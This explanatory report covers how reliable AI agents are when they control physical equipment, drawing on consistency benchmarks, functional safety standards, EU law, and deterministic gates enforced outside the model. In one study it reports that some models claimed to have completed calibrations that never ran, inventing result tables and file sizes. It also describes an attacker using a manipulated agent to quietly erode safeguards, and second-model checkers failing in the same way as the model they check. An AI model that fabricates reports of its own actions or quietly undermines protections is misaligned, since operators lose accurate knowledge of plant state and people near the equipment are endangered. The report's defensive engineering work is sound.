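Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones didn't reliably improve on both sets. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. The agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action each time than at doing them in the same order, and order could matter a great deal when an agent has to close a valve before starting a pump.

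In *New Paper*, an earlier summary of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% for 14 models. According to the later version, readers found a mistake in an earlier calculation of this measure, so those percentages may have changed.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how similar agents' tool calls were when they repeated a task. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but 0.69 for the values passed to them. For deliberately vague requests, the similarity of the values dropped to 0.52.

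Variation in the values did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That is reasonable for the office tasks, where much of the variation was in the wording of a search or the format of a date. It would be a poor assumption for a heater, where the tool is nearly always "set temperature" and the danger comes entirely from the value, such as 75 instead of 24.

Two later studies included newer models and harder technical work:

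| | *AeroCopilotBench* | *ChiProgramBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Emergencies in a simulated cockpit | Working out a circuit from tests on its pins, then rebuilding it |
| Design | 12 models, 73 tasks, 3 runs each | 18 tasks, 2 runs each |
| Tasks passed in every run | 2.7% to 53.4%, depending on the model | GPT-6-Astra 27.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 33.3% |

In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 30.6% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures. Failed runs often left out a required step that the same model had carried out in another run of the same task. This was true of 44% to 89% of the missing steps, depending on the model, so the model often had the necessary knowledge and didn't use it. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), GPT-6-Astra's figure rose to 38.9% when the agent also received guidance about the circuit's function, but Claude Opus 5.5's stayed the same. With only 18 tasks, that rise amounts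 to two circuits.

All these tasks are much harder than setting a thermostat, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would get a thermostat wrong. They are more useful for judging whether failures on repeated runs are independent. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 59.4% of its cockpit runs. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have passed all three runs on about 21% of tasks, but it did so on 42.5%. For Qwen3.7-Max, the expected figure is 20% and the actual figure is 50.7%. Successes and failures were concentrated on particular tasks, as one would expect if the failures were systematic.

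### Asking the same model twice

This concentration weakens the idea of having a model check its own commands. If a model errs on 1% of requests, it is tempting to multiply 0.01 by 0.01 and conclude that two runs will both be wrong only once in 10,000 requests. That would be true if every request were equally difficult. When difficulty varies, the correct formula is

chance that both runs are wrong = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate across requests

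Suppose 2% of requests are hard, and the model gets those wrong half the time but never errs on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%. Both runs will be wrong on a quarter of the hard requests, or one request in 200. That is 50 times the rate of one in 10,000 that comes from multiplying 1% by 1%.

In this example, a majority vote among three runs leaves the overall error rate at 1%. Each run has an independent 50% chance of being wrong on a hard request, so the majority is also wrong half the time. Acting only when two runs agree halves the number of wrong commands, but the equipment then needs a safe way to wait on the 1% of requests where they disagree. If the model were wrong on its hard requests every time, neither method would catch any of those errors.

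Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in conventional software. Engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that their mistakes would differ. Experiments showed some improvement over a single version, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. Different teams made similar mistakes, and even versions with nothing in common tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at the failure rates that critical systems require, so anyone who relies on independence is assuming it.

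If a second copy of a language model supervises the first, it may misread the same tool description in the same way. A model from another company would probably share fewer mistakes, but it would still receive the same ambiguous requests and faulty sensor readings. To claim that the pair is more reliable than one model, a designer would have to measure how often both fail together, which takes as many trials as measuring any other probability that small.

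### What other evidence could support

Numbers may still be useful. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

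Experience in service is the most direct evidence. An agent in 100,000 homes collects 30 million hours in under two weeks. If the supplier logs every command, can tell which ones were wrong and doesn't change the model during that time, it could support a claim that wrong commands occur at a rate of around 10⁻⁵ an hour, perhaps lower. The supplier can use that rate to estimate how often an accident would happen without protection. The rate doesn't show that the agent would respond correctly to a rare emergency, because two weeks in ordinary homes may include very few emergencies. Even a long record can mislead when every copy has the same fault. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

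Testing can support a stronger claim about a narrow model. Suppose a small model chooses a fan speed from the temperature, in whole degrees from 0 to 99, and the hour of the day. It has only 2,400 possible inputs, and if it always gives the same output for the same input, a tester can check them all without relying on statistics. The result holds until someone changes the model, though it doesn't cover a sensor that reports the wrong temperature. Nobody can test every input to a model that accepts free text. Testing such a model could reasonably support a claim of, at best, perhaps one failure in 10 or 100 demands, for a fixed version and a well-understood set of requests. The one-in-10 figure matches the limit in IEC 61511, which allows an ordinary control system to be credited with at most a tenfold risk reduction.

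Bayesian methods let a developer combine test results with other evidence, such as careful design. Littlewood and Strigini show that the conclusion depends heavily on the developer's starting belief. A developer who wanted to claim a median of a million hours to the next failure after only 1,000 hours of testing would essentially have to believe the claim before the test began.

Conservative versions of the method require the assessor to state only one belief, such as a 90% chance that the program has no dangerous faults, and assume the worst about the other 10%. After 1,000 clean trials, the probability of failure on the next one is then at most about 1 in 25,000. With a starting belief of 50%, it is at most about 1 in 3,600. An assessor might justify such confidence in a 50-line program that compares a temperature with a limit. It is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a language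 model, which everyone expects to make some mistakes. For comparison, Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never assumed a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, even for software written specially for safety.

Bensalem and colleagues propose probabilistic guarantees for a three-layer design. The layers check the plan against the user's intentions and rules, the state of the surroundings, and the machine's movements. Each layer's property is guaranteed to hold with a stated probability, provided the previous layer has worked correctly. Engineers can combine these guarantees without assuming that the properties are independent. If each property holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97, because the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their failure chances, 0.03.

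Safe operation in this design requires all three properties, so the combined probability cannot exceed that of the least reliable layer. If a language model checks the user's intentions and is right 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at most 99% of the time, even with perfect control of the robot's movements. The 99% must also come from measurements, and Bensalem and colleagues list keeping such guarantees valid as conditions drift among the unsolved problems.

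## Keeping the agent out of the protective role

Process engineers let an ordinary controller run a reactor, assume that it will go wrong at some point, and make something else the last safeguard against an explosion. An agent can take the controller's place in this arrangement without anyone having to show that its error rate meets an integrity level.

### Two systems on one reactor

In a chemical reactor heated by steam, a controller reads the temperature and adjusts a valve in the steam line. If the contents get too hot, the reaction speeds up, releases more heat and can burst the vessel. A separate shutdown system may therefore have its own temperature sensor and logic, and a second steam valve that closes at a fixed trip temperature. The controller performs a control function, and the shutdown system performs a safety function.

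Every part of the shutdown system needs to be separate from the controller. If both relied on one sensor and it read too low, the controller would add heat and the shutdown system would not react. If both relied on one valve and it stuck open, neither could stop the steam. If the controller could write to the shutdown system's settings, a wrong command could raise the trip temperature.

When an agent takes over the steam valve, an analyst can treat its wrong commands as an initiating cause, just like a sticking valve or an operator's slip. Koelemij points out in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that a process responds only to its own physical and chemical state. A runaway reaction can follow the same course whether an operator, a software defect or an AI decision started it, and the second steam valve closes at the same temperature in each case.

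Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, would not let AI systems change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. Koelemij also warns that someone who has manipulated an agent could use it to do harm gradually, by moving settings a little at a time, postponing maintenance and lowering the priority of alarms. Each step might look reasonable. A fixed trip temperature protects against gradual changes to settings, but not against neglected maintenance of the safeguards.

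### How much credit a control system may have

Many ordinary controllers are very reliable, but IEC 61508 limits how reliable an analyst may assume they are. Unless the company builds the control system as a safety system, the analyst may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for it. IEC 61511 sets the same limit for process plants. This rate equals about 0.088 dangerous failures a year, or one about every 11 years.

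The limit is also the upper bound of SIL 1 in the hourly column. Anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a safety integrity level, and must build and assess the controller to that level.

Even a rate above the limit needs evidence, which under IEC 61508 can come from operating experience in a similar application, a recognised method of reliability analysis, or an industry database. The analyst must also consider every reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure. A simple valve controller has few of these, but for an agent, the safest assumption is that they include every command its tools allow, sent at the worst possible moment.

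Under this limit, the analyst would have to enter a rate of 0.088 dangerous errors a year even if a supplier could show that its agent made only one in 1,000 years. A more reliable agent would make the plant safer, but it would not justify weaker protection.

A control system can also act as a safeguard when something else starts the accident, for example by closing the steam valve after a cooling pump fails. IEC 61511 lets the analyst credit it with at most a tenfold risk reduction. If the control system starts the accident, the analyst may count at most one other control function as a protection layer, and only if it is separate from the part that failed. A second copy of the same model would probably not qualify, because both copies tend to fail on the same requests.

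### A worked example: the steam valve

Layer-of-protection analysis combines these figures. The analyst divides by a tolerable frequency as before, but first multiplies the frequency of the initiating cause by the failure probability of each independent protection layer:

required risk reduction = initiating frequency × failure probabilities of the existing layers ÷ tolerable frequency

Suppose the reactor has no automatic shutdown system yet, and the analyst needs to know how dependable one should be. The figures in this example are illustrative. The company tolerates a burst vessel once in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. A mechanical relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, fails 1 time in 100. An operator who hears a high-temperature alarm and shuts off the steam by hand fails 1 time in 10.

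With a conventional controller at the lowest failure rate the standards allow, the vessel would burst 0.088 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000088 times a year. Dividing this by 10⁻⁵ gives a required risk reduction factor of about 9.

| What controls the steam | Dangerous errors a year | Relief valve fails | Operator fails | Required reduction | Level of the shutdown function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.088 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | About 9 | Below SIL 1 |
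| Agent | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 50 | SIL 1 |
| Agent that also handles the alarms | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | No credit | 500 | SIL 2 |

The first row still needs another safeguard, because the accident would happen nine times as often as the company tolerates. A separate function in the control system would be enough if it received the maximum credit, a tenfold reduction in frequency.

In the second row, the agent makes one dangerous error every two years. If it sends 20 commands a day, that is one error in 14,600 commands. That rate would be good for most software, but the plant still needs a shutdown function built to SIL 1.

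In the third row, the agent controls steam just as well, but it also decides which alarms to pass on to the operator. If it misread the temperature when it set the valve, it may dismiss the alarm for the same reason. The operator is therefore no longer an independent protection layer, and the required reduction rises tenfold. The company could count the operator as an independent layer again if it wired a separate temperature sensor directly to a horn and a lamp.

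Other changes can have similar effects:

- An operator who rarely runs the reactor by hand may respond less reliably. If the operator in the second row failed 1 time in 4, the required reduction would be 125, which is SIL 2.
- If the agent schedules maintenance and tests the relief valve every four years instead of every two, hidden faults last twice as long. The valve's average failure probability roughly doubles to 0.02, and the required reduction rises from 50 to 100, the boundary with SIL 2.
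- Engineers size a relief valve for particular accidents. If the agent can also add reactants while the steam is on, the pressure may rise faster than the valve can release it. If a tenth of the agent's dangerous errors were of this kind, those errors alone would require a reduction of 500.

If the tolerable frequency covers a burst vessel from any cause, a full analysis would include other initiating causes, such as a steam valve that sticks open.

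The figure of 0.5 errors a year is a guess, but the analyst doesn't need a precise one, because any rate from 0.1 to 1 a year leads to SIL 1 if the other figures stay the same. By the earlier rule for failure-free running, three years of operation without a dangerous error would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one a year. Between them, 100 identical installations could accumulate those three years in 11 days. This evidence has the usual weaknesses, but it is far easier to obtain than evidence that the agent itself meets SIL 1 or SIL 2.

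The three layers still protect the plant during an attack, but the calculation fits less well because an error rate from ordinary use doesn't predict how often an attacker will test them. If the shutdown function fails 1 time in 50, all three layers fail together once in 50,000 demands. Someone who took control of the agent and overheated the reactor 100 times would then have up to a 1 in 500 chance of bursting it, if nobody stopped the attack.

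### Where AI can sit in a safety design

The best-known guide to these choices is ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety. It covers three arrangements:

- AI can work inside a safety function, such as a camera system that recognises a person and stops a machine.
- Conventional safety functions can protect people from equipment that AI controls, as in the reactor example.
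- AI can help engineers design a safety function that contains no AI when it runs.

In the third arrangement, an AI mistake can still end up in the protective system. If a model writes the shutdown program with the wrong trip temperature and the reviewers miss it, the system will close the valve too late every time.

The technical report also grades each use of AI by how it could affect a safety function. It has six usage levels, which might apply to the reactor as follows:

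| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A learned model decides when to shut off the steam |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model looks for faults in the shutdown sensors |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that makes decisions | A model writes the shutdown program |
| B2 | Helps develop a function that doesn't make decisions | A model writes a program that reports sensor faults |
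| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent controls the steam valve |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separation prevents any effect on it | An agent writes production reports from a one-way copy of the data |

An agent that controls the steam valve is at level C because its errors change how often the shutdown system has to act. Giving the agent control of the shutdown system would move it to A1.

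A second scale classifies the technology itself. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* that engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety methods. Those methods cover only part of the work for class II and are unsuitable for class III. At level D, existing ways of reducing risk are enough. A small model might qualify for class I if a tester can check its every input. A language model that accepts free text would probably belong in class III if proposed for a safety function.

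KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, commented on a draft of the report in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. The commentary objects that the scheme ignores the risk of the whole system. A learned stop function is at level A1 whether it stops a small conveyor or a metal press that could crush someone. A designer therefore needs the SIL or PL as well as the usage level.

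#### A hydrogen leak on a ship

Flehmig and colleagues applied the scheme to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air, and people can't see or smell it. Conventional sensors show the current concentration but don't predict how it will change. A detailed physical simulation could predict this, but it takes hours to run and a leak develops in seconds.

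Flehmig and colleagues therefore trained one model to estimate how fast hydrogen is escaping and another to forecast where it will spread. The forecast includes an uncertainty range so that operators can judge how far to rely on it, and it may let them act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If the gas does reach that concentration, a separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic stops the transfer, whatever the models predict.

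They place their system at level D. That is debatable, since the forecast is supposed to make emergency shutdowns less frequent, and the technical report's example of level C is a change in how often a safety system acts. A falsely reassuring forecast could also discourage an operator from stopping the transfer by hand. The forecast and the shutdown may also use the same sensors, so one faulty sensor could affect both. However, the automatic shutdown doesn't depend on the models' output, so a bad forecast can't keep the valves open.

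The results don't yet show how well the forecasts would work on a ship. Flehmig and colleagues found no public data from a ship's tank room, so they used measurements from a rectangular channel with open ends.

The design combines protective patterns that the technical report suggests, including a supervisor and checks on the models. Another pattern is a simple non-AI back-up. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a presentation on the draft report, notes that the back-up may perform less well than the AI and may even take no action. A back-up that takes no action would suit a hydrogen transfer, which can stop, better than a pump that has to keep a reactor cool.

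#### Standards still in progress

TR 5469 offers information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to go further. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. The *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 keeps the three arrangements and adds general guidance on how security threats can affect safety.

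None of this yet gives designers a finished specification to follow. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

One row in IEC 61508's tables of software techniques covers using AI to correct faults in running software, so it doesn't settle whether a learned model may detect a person. People sometimes claim that the standard already advises against AI at SIL 2 and above, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) bases this claim on that row. Some other standards do forbid AI, as TR 5469 acknowledges, and the same paper gives examples from nuclear power and aviation.

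### What the security agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. "Safety" in the guidance always means functional safety.

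The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that a language model can generate plausible but false information. They don't cite a measured error rate, and better models could weaken both reasons. But a more accurate model would still have to meet the other requirements of an integrity level, such as tolerating faults and following a controlled development process.

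CISA and its partners are less restrictive about using smaller models near safety equipment. They note that some industrial controllers already run lightweight trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. They associate language models mostly with office and business networks, where the models may work on data exported from the plant.

For AI that does control equipment, the agencies recommend limiting active control without human involvement and providing a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network to the AI, so that the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into the network. This works for an agent that writes maintenance advice, but not for one that sets the steam valve, because that agent has to send commands into the network.

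The guidance also supports lowering the operator's credit in the reactor example. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and that people who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually. An analyst who added an agent but left the operator's failure probability at 1 in 10 would need to explain why these effects didn't apply.

All of this advice is voluntary, and the agencies state that it creates no legal obligations.

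### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, sets legally binding rules for safety functions that depend on machine learning. Manufacturers can often declare for themselves that a machine complies, but if a safety function has fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, they need an assessment by a notified body. This is an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such work.

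The rules cover both safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine. It is debatable whether they cover a model that finished learning at the factory and no longer changes. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before treating such a model as exempt.

The regulation also has technical requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy:

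- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that this data is kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles under Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have produced a regulated safety component. That could be right if the manufacturer relies on the file to protect people. Even then, the machine-learning category wouldn't require a notified body to assess the file, because a fixed speed limit doesn't learn. If a separate, properly rated stop function protects people, the manufacturer can treat the file as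 part of ordinary control.

#### Safety components under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, changed the meaning of "safety component".

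Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Functional safety engineers would call an agent that moves a robot arm part of the control function, since its job is to move castings. Under the AI Act, the same agent could be a safety component if a wrong movement might crush someone. The Act's definition doesn't specify whether to count other safeguards. A manufacturer has a better argument that the agent's failure alone endangers nobody if the arm has an independent light curtain.

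For machinery, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, expects this to spare manufacturers a second assessment, but adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

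| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its existing rules on learned safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, including safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, such as gas appliances, and the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

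In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the wait until 2028. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements remain in force. Workers will therefore have legal protection, but it won't include all the AI-specific duties that the original plan would have added.

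Ståhl and Romani also imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows the driver or a safety representative why. The Machinery Regulation's rule on recording safety decisions would help only partly. It lets national authorities see the data to check whether the machine complies, but it doesn't give the driver that right.

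Ståhl and Romani worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. Their concern is more relevant to a future amendment than to the current text, which should still cover the forklift's system because it is meant to prevent collisions.

### Whether AI should ever protect people

Koelemij accepts AI in control and optimisation if people can limit, monitor and override it. Protection has to work after control has failed, so Koelemij wants protection layers to be deterministic, independently validated and separate from any adaptive or probabilistic system. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes a similar position on warehouses.

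The argument is convincing for the reactor. A thermometer can measure the hazard directly, and the valve can be closed based on a simple comparison of the reading with a limit. A language model might predict the rise in temperature earlier, but the plant can use that prediction and still keep the comparison. Replacing the comparison with the model would give up well-understood protection for little or no gain.

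The argument is less convincing for the forklift. A conventional laser scanner can detect an object ahead, but it can't reliably tell a person from a pallet. If it stopped the truck for every object, the truck could hardly work in a narrow aisle. A learned camera system may be able to tell them apart. Rejecting the camera system because it sometimes fails could leave the driver as the only protection.

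Suppose people step into the forklift's path ten times a year and the driver fails to stop once in 100 times. A collision would happen about once in ten years. A detector that missed one person in ten would reduce that to once in 100 years, provided its misses were independent of the driver's failures. If drivers began to rely on the detector and failed to stop once in ten times, collisions would again happen about once in ten years. These figures are illustrative, but they show why testing the detector alone isn't enough.

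The driver and the detector may also fail together, because neither has much time to react to someone who steps out from behind a stack of boxes. A warehouse could reduce that danger without AI by separating walkways from truck routes, lowering speeds and keeping corners clear. These measures should come first, as IEC 61508's order of preference suggests, but some sites will still have people and trucks in the same aisles.

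Evidence that a learned safety function works is often hardest to get where the function would be most useful. According to TR 5469, people often turn to AI when a phenomenon is too complex or too hard to observe to have a scientific model. The trained model may then be neither transparent nor complete, so it is difficult to show that it meets functional safety requirements. For example, engineers have no formula for what a person looks like from a forklift, so they can't check a person detector against one.

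CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* describes SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that is trying to close this gap by finding ways to hold machine learning software to the same safety requirements as other software in critical systems. The project starts from the view that functional safety standards don't fit the way developers build machine learning software. This supports Koelemij's caution about present systems, but it doesn't show that the problem can't be solved.

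Learned safety functions should therefore not be banned outright. A learned detector can be reasonable if no conventional sensor can recognise the hazard, the detector adds to existing protection without replacing any, and the machine stops when the detector loses its input. Until there is strong evidence from realistic use, the analyst should give the detector little or no credit when deciding how dependable the other safeguards must be.

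That case doesn't extend to AI agents. The forklift's detector has one narrow task, and engineers can freeze the model and test it on recorded scenes. An agent accepts open-ended requests, reads text that strangers may have written and chooses among many tools. It also has no sensors of its own, so it can't notice a person the forklift's camera missed. Koelemij's "never" is the right rule, on present evidence, for an agent in the protective role.

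An agent may still be useful in an emergency if it can request a shutdown but can't delay, cancel or prevent one. It might notice a leak in a camera image before any gas sensor responds. The analyst would not count the agent as a safeguard, so the plant would have to be safe enough even if the agent never made a request. False alarms interrupt production, and some processes are most dangerous while stopping or restarting, so the company would need to check that the reactor could safely withstand as many shutdowns as the agent might request.

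## Limits enforced outside the model

Even when a separate system protects people, that system has to work every time a dangerous command reaches an actuator. Designers can stop many of these commands earlier. The table lists five kinds of limit, ordered from easiest to hardest for a wrong command to get past.

| Limit | What it reads | What it decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the model | The request, the rules and any sensor data the model looks up | Which command to issue | The model overlooks or misapplies a rule |
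| A second model as checker | The rules, the proposed command and the sensor data | Allow or block | The checker misjudges the case, perhaps for the same reason as the first model |
| A deterministic gate | Specific values in the command and in stored data | Allow or block, by fixed rules | A rule is missing or a stored value is wrong |
| Envelope limits in the device controller | The commanded value and the device's own position, speed or temperature | Refuse, cap or stop | The value suits the device but not the situation |
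| A hard-wired interlock | One physical condition, such as an open guard | Whether power can reach the actuator | A switch sticks or someone defeats it |

The limits that are hardest to bypass also use the least information about the situation. An interlock can't distinguish a resident from a burglar, while a model might detect something unusual that no rule covers. Most equipment therefore needs more than one kind of limit.

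### Guarding a front door with instructions or a second model

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three limits on one task. A language model controlled a home's door locks, and another agent asked it to unlock the front door. The model was supposed to do so only if a stored record of the home met seven conditions. The study used 60 records that broke a condition and 60 that met all seven. It tested four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran two of them both with and without written reasoning. None of these six set-ups had a real lock attached.

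| Safeguard | Unauthorised requests carried out, on average | Range across the six set-ups | Authorised requests not carried out, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 45.8–100% | 1% |
| One-line rule to confirm that the resident is home | 91% | 82.5–100% | 4% |
| Full written policy | 25% | 6.7–88.3% | 17% |
| Second model as checker | 18% | 2.5–47.5% | 9% |
| Deterministic gate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

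The one-line rule looks worse than no rule because of a single model. Without a rule, Mistral Small often stopped without acting, but with the rule it unlocked the door every time. Across the other five set-ups, the rule reduced the average from 95% to 89%.

In 177 of the 183 wrongful unlocks with the full policy, the model had already looked up the record that should have stopped it. The models accepted nearly right values more often than plainly wrong ones. They accepted 33% of presence readings that were one or two seconds too old and 69% of entries that differed only in capitalization, compared with 14% of plainly wrong values.

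The averages somewhat overstate the physical danger, because some of these near misses would matter little. A resident who was at the door 31 seconds ago, for example, is probably still there. But two accounts can differ only by a capital letter, and accepting one in seven plainly wrong values is far too lax for a front door.

The best checker, Gemma with written reasoning, allowed 3 of 120 unauthorised requests and blocked no authorised ones. Without written reasoning, Gemma allowed only 5 but blocked 40% of the authorised requests. A household would probably turn off a checker that blocked authorised requests that often.

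Zhan and colleagues used compressed models that run on local hardware, so the strongest commercial models may follow a policy better. But those models' refusals can still be a weak barrier. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a benchmark that put three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in charge of real robot arms. The systems explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials of deliberately hazardous tasks, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. That count doesn't show how many of the other trials would have injured anyone, because a robot that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task.

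### The gate's policy for the door

A deterministic gate is ordinary code outside the model that allows or blocks each command by fixed rules. The gate that Zhan and colleagues built relies on a temporary permit, which a trusted program called the root agent issues. The gate unlocks the front door only if all seven conditions hold:

| Condition | Example of a request the gate blocks |
|---|---|
| The root agent issued the permit | Another agent wrote its own permit |
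| The permit belongs to the agent that is asking | The cleaning agent uses the manager agent's permit |
| The permit covers unlocking the front door | The permit covers the back door |
| The permit matches the current version of the home's record | The record has changed since the root agent issued the permit |
| A phone, a camera or the door button detected the resident | The only evidence is a television that is on |
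| That reading is less than 30 seconds old | The reading is from three minutes ago |
| The home is not in vacation or lockdown mode | The family is on holiday |

Suppose the manager agent holds a valid permit and the resident's phone registers at the door at 18:00:00. A request at 18:00:20 passes. The gate would block the same request at 18:00:30, because the reading must be less than 30 seconds old. It would also block the request if the reading were missing or had a future timestamp. The gate records which conditions failed for each refusal.

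The gate takes the sender's identity from the message broker, the program that passes messages between agents. It never reads the message's free text, so nothing another agent writes there can change the decision.

Zhan and colleagues wrote five such policies, for locks, a siren and a camera, and generated requests that broke them in different ways. The gate blocked all 682 violations and admitted all 150 authorised requests. A typical decision took about a millisecond, whereas a model applying the full written policy took 0.4 to 5.4 seconds.

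If the 682 violations had been random trials, they would show only that the gate fails less than 0.44% of the time, with 95% confidence. But the gate's code is fixed, so testers can check it more systematically than a model. For the front-door policy, they also tried 378,000 combinations of values, and the gate admitted exactly the 54 that met every condition.

These tests show that the code applies its policy correctly, but the policy could still be wrong. When Zhan and colleagues removed the two conditions on the resident's presence, the gate admitted all 24 requests that had a stale or unacceptable presence reading.

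#### Models as authors of the policy

The same models were much better at writing policies than at applying them. Each of the six set-ups was given the rules in prose and a list of valid fields, and translated the five policies into the gate's format. Of the 30 results, 28 passed an automatic check at the first attempt and the other two passed after one correction. Mistral Small, which had wrongly unlocked the door 88% of the time when given the full policy, got all five right at the first attempt.

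Models will also weaken a policy if someone asks them to. Zhan and colleagues asked for two changes that loosened the front-door policy, and all six set-ups complied both times. Additional code compared each new policy with the old one and blocked all 12 loosened versions. It accepts stricter policies automatically and leaves the owner to decide on any other change.

A stricter policy isn't always safer. Tighter conditions on opening a vent could keep it shut while carbon monoxide builds up. Approving stricter rules automatically is reasonable for a front door that people can always open by hand from inside, but a ventilation system needs someone to review both stricter and looser rules.

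### Motor commands at a synchrotron

A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays for experiments. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe an agent system at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The system mainly analyses data, but it can also move the motors that position equipment. Before it sends a motor command, ordinary code on the motor server makes five checks:

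- The target is within the motor's permitted range.
- The limit switches, which detect the ends of travel, allow the move.
- The move covers no more than half the motor's range.
- The speed is within bounds.
- A continuous movement doesn't last too long.

Tripathi and colleagues tested these checks on a simulated motor controller, using four commercial models and 50 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe commands. When the safety rules were only in the model's instructions, 15 of the 200 trials produced a dangerous command, compared with none when the rules were in code. Nine of the 15 commands were moves that were too large, and four had targets out of range.

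The models were more capable than those in the door-lock study, but the written rules still failed 7.5% of the time. The zero failure rate is weaker evidence than the gate's result on the front door, because refusal was the right answer in all 50 scenarios. Code that blocked every command would have scored just as well. Zhan and colleagues also tested 150 authorised requests, which rule out the possibility that their gate blocked everything.

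Checks on single moves also leave gaps. An agent could cover 80% of a motor's range in two moves of 40%. None of the five checks compares the positions of two motors, so motors might collide even if each stays within its own limits. The test scenarios included rapid moves of several motors at once, but slower combinations could be harder to spot.

APEXA also checks for commands that never ran. The software that connects it to its models can drop a tool call without reporting it. Some models then described a complete calibration that had not happened, with a results table and the sizes of files that didn't exist. APEXA's code looks for evidence that a tool ran. If it finds none, it makes the model try again, and after repeated failures it reports that nothing was executed.

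The same fault would be dangerous if an agent reported that it had closed a gas valve. The valve might have stuck even though the command ran, so the report should come from a sensor on the valve.

### Limits in the device and in the wiring

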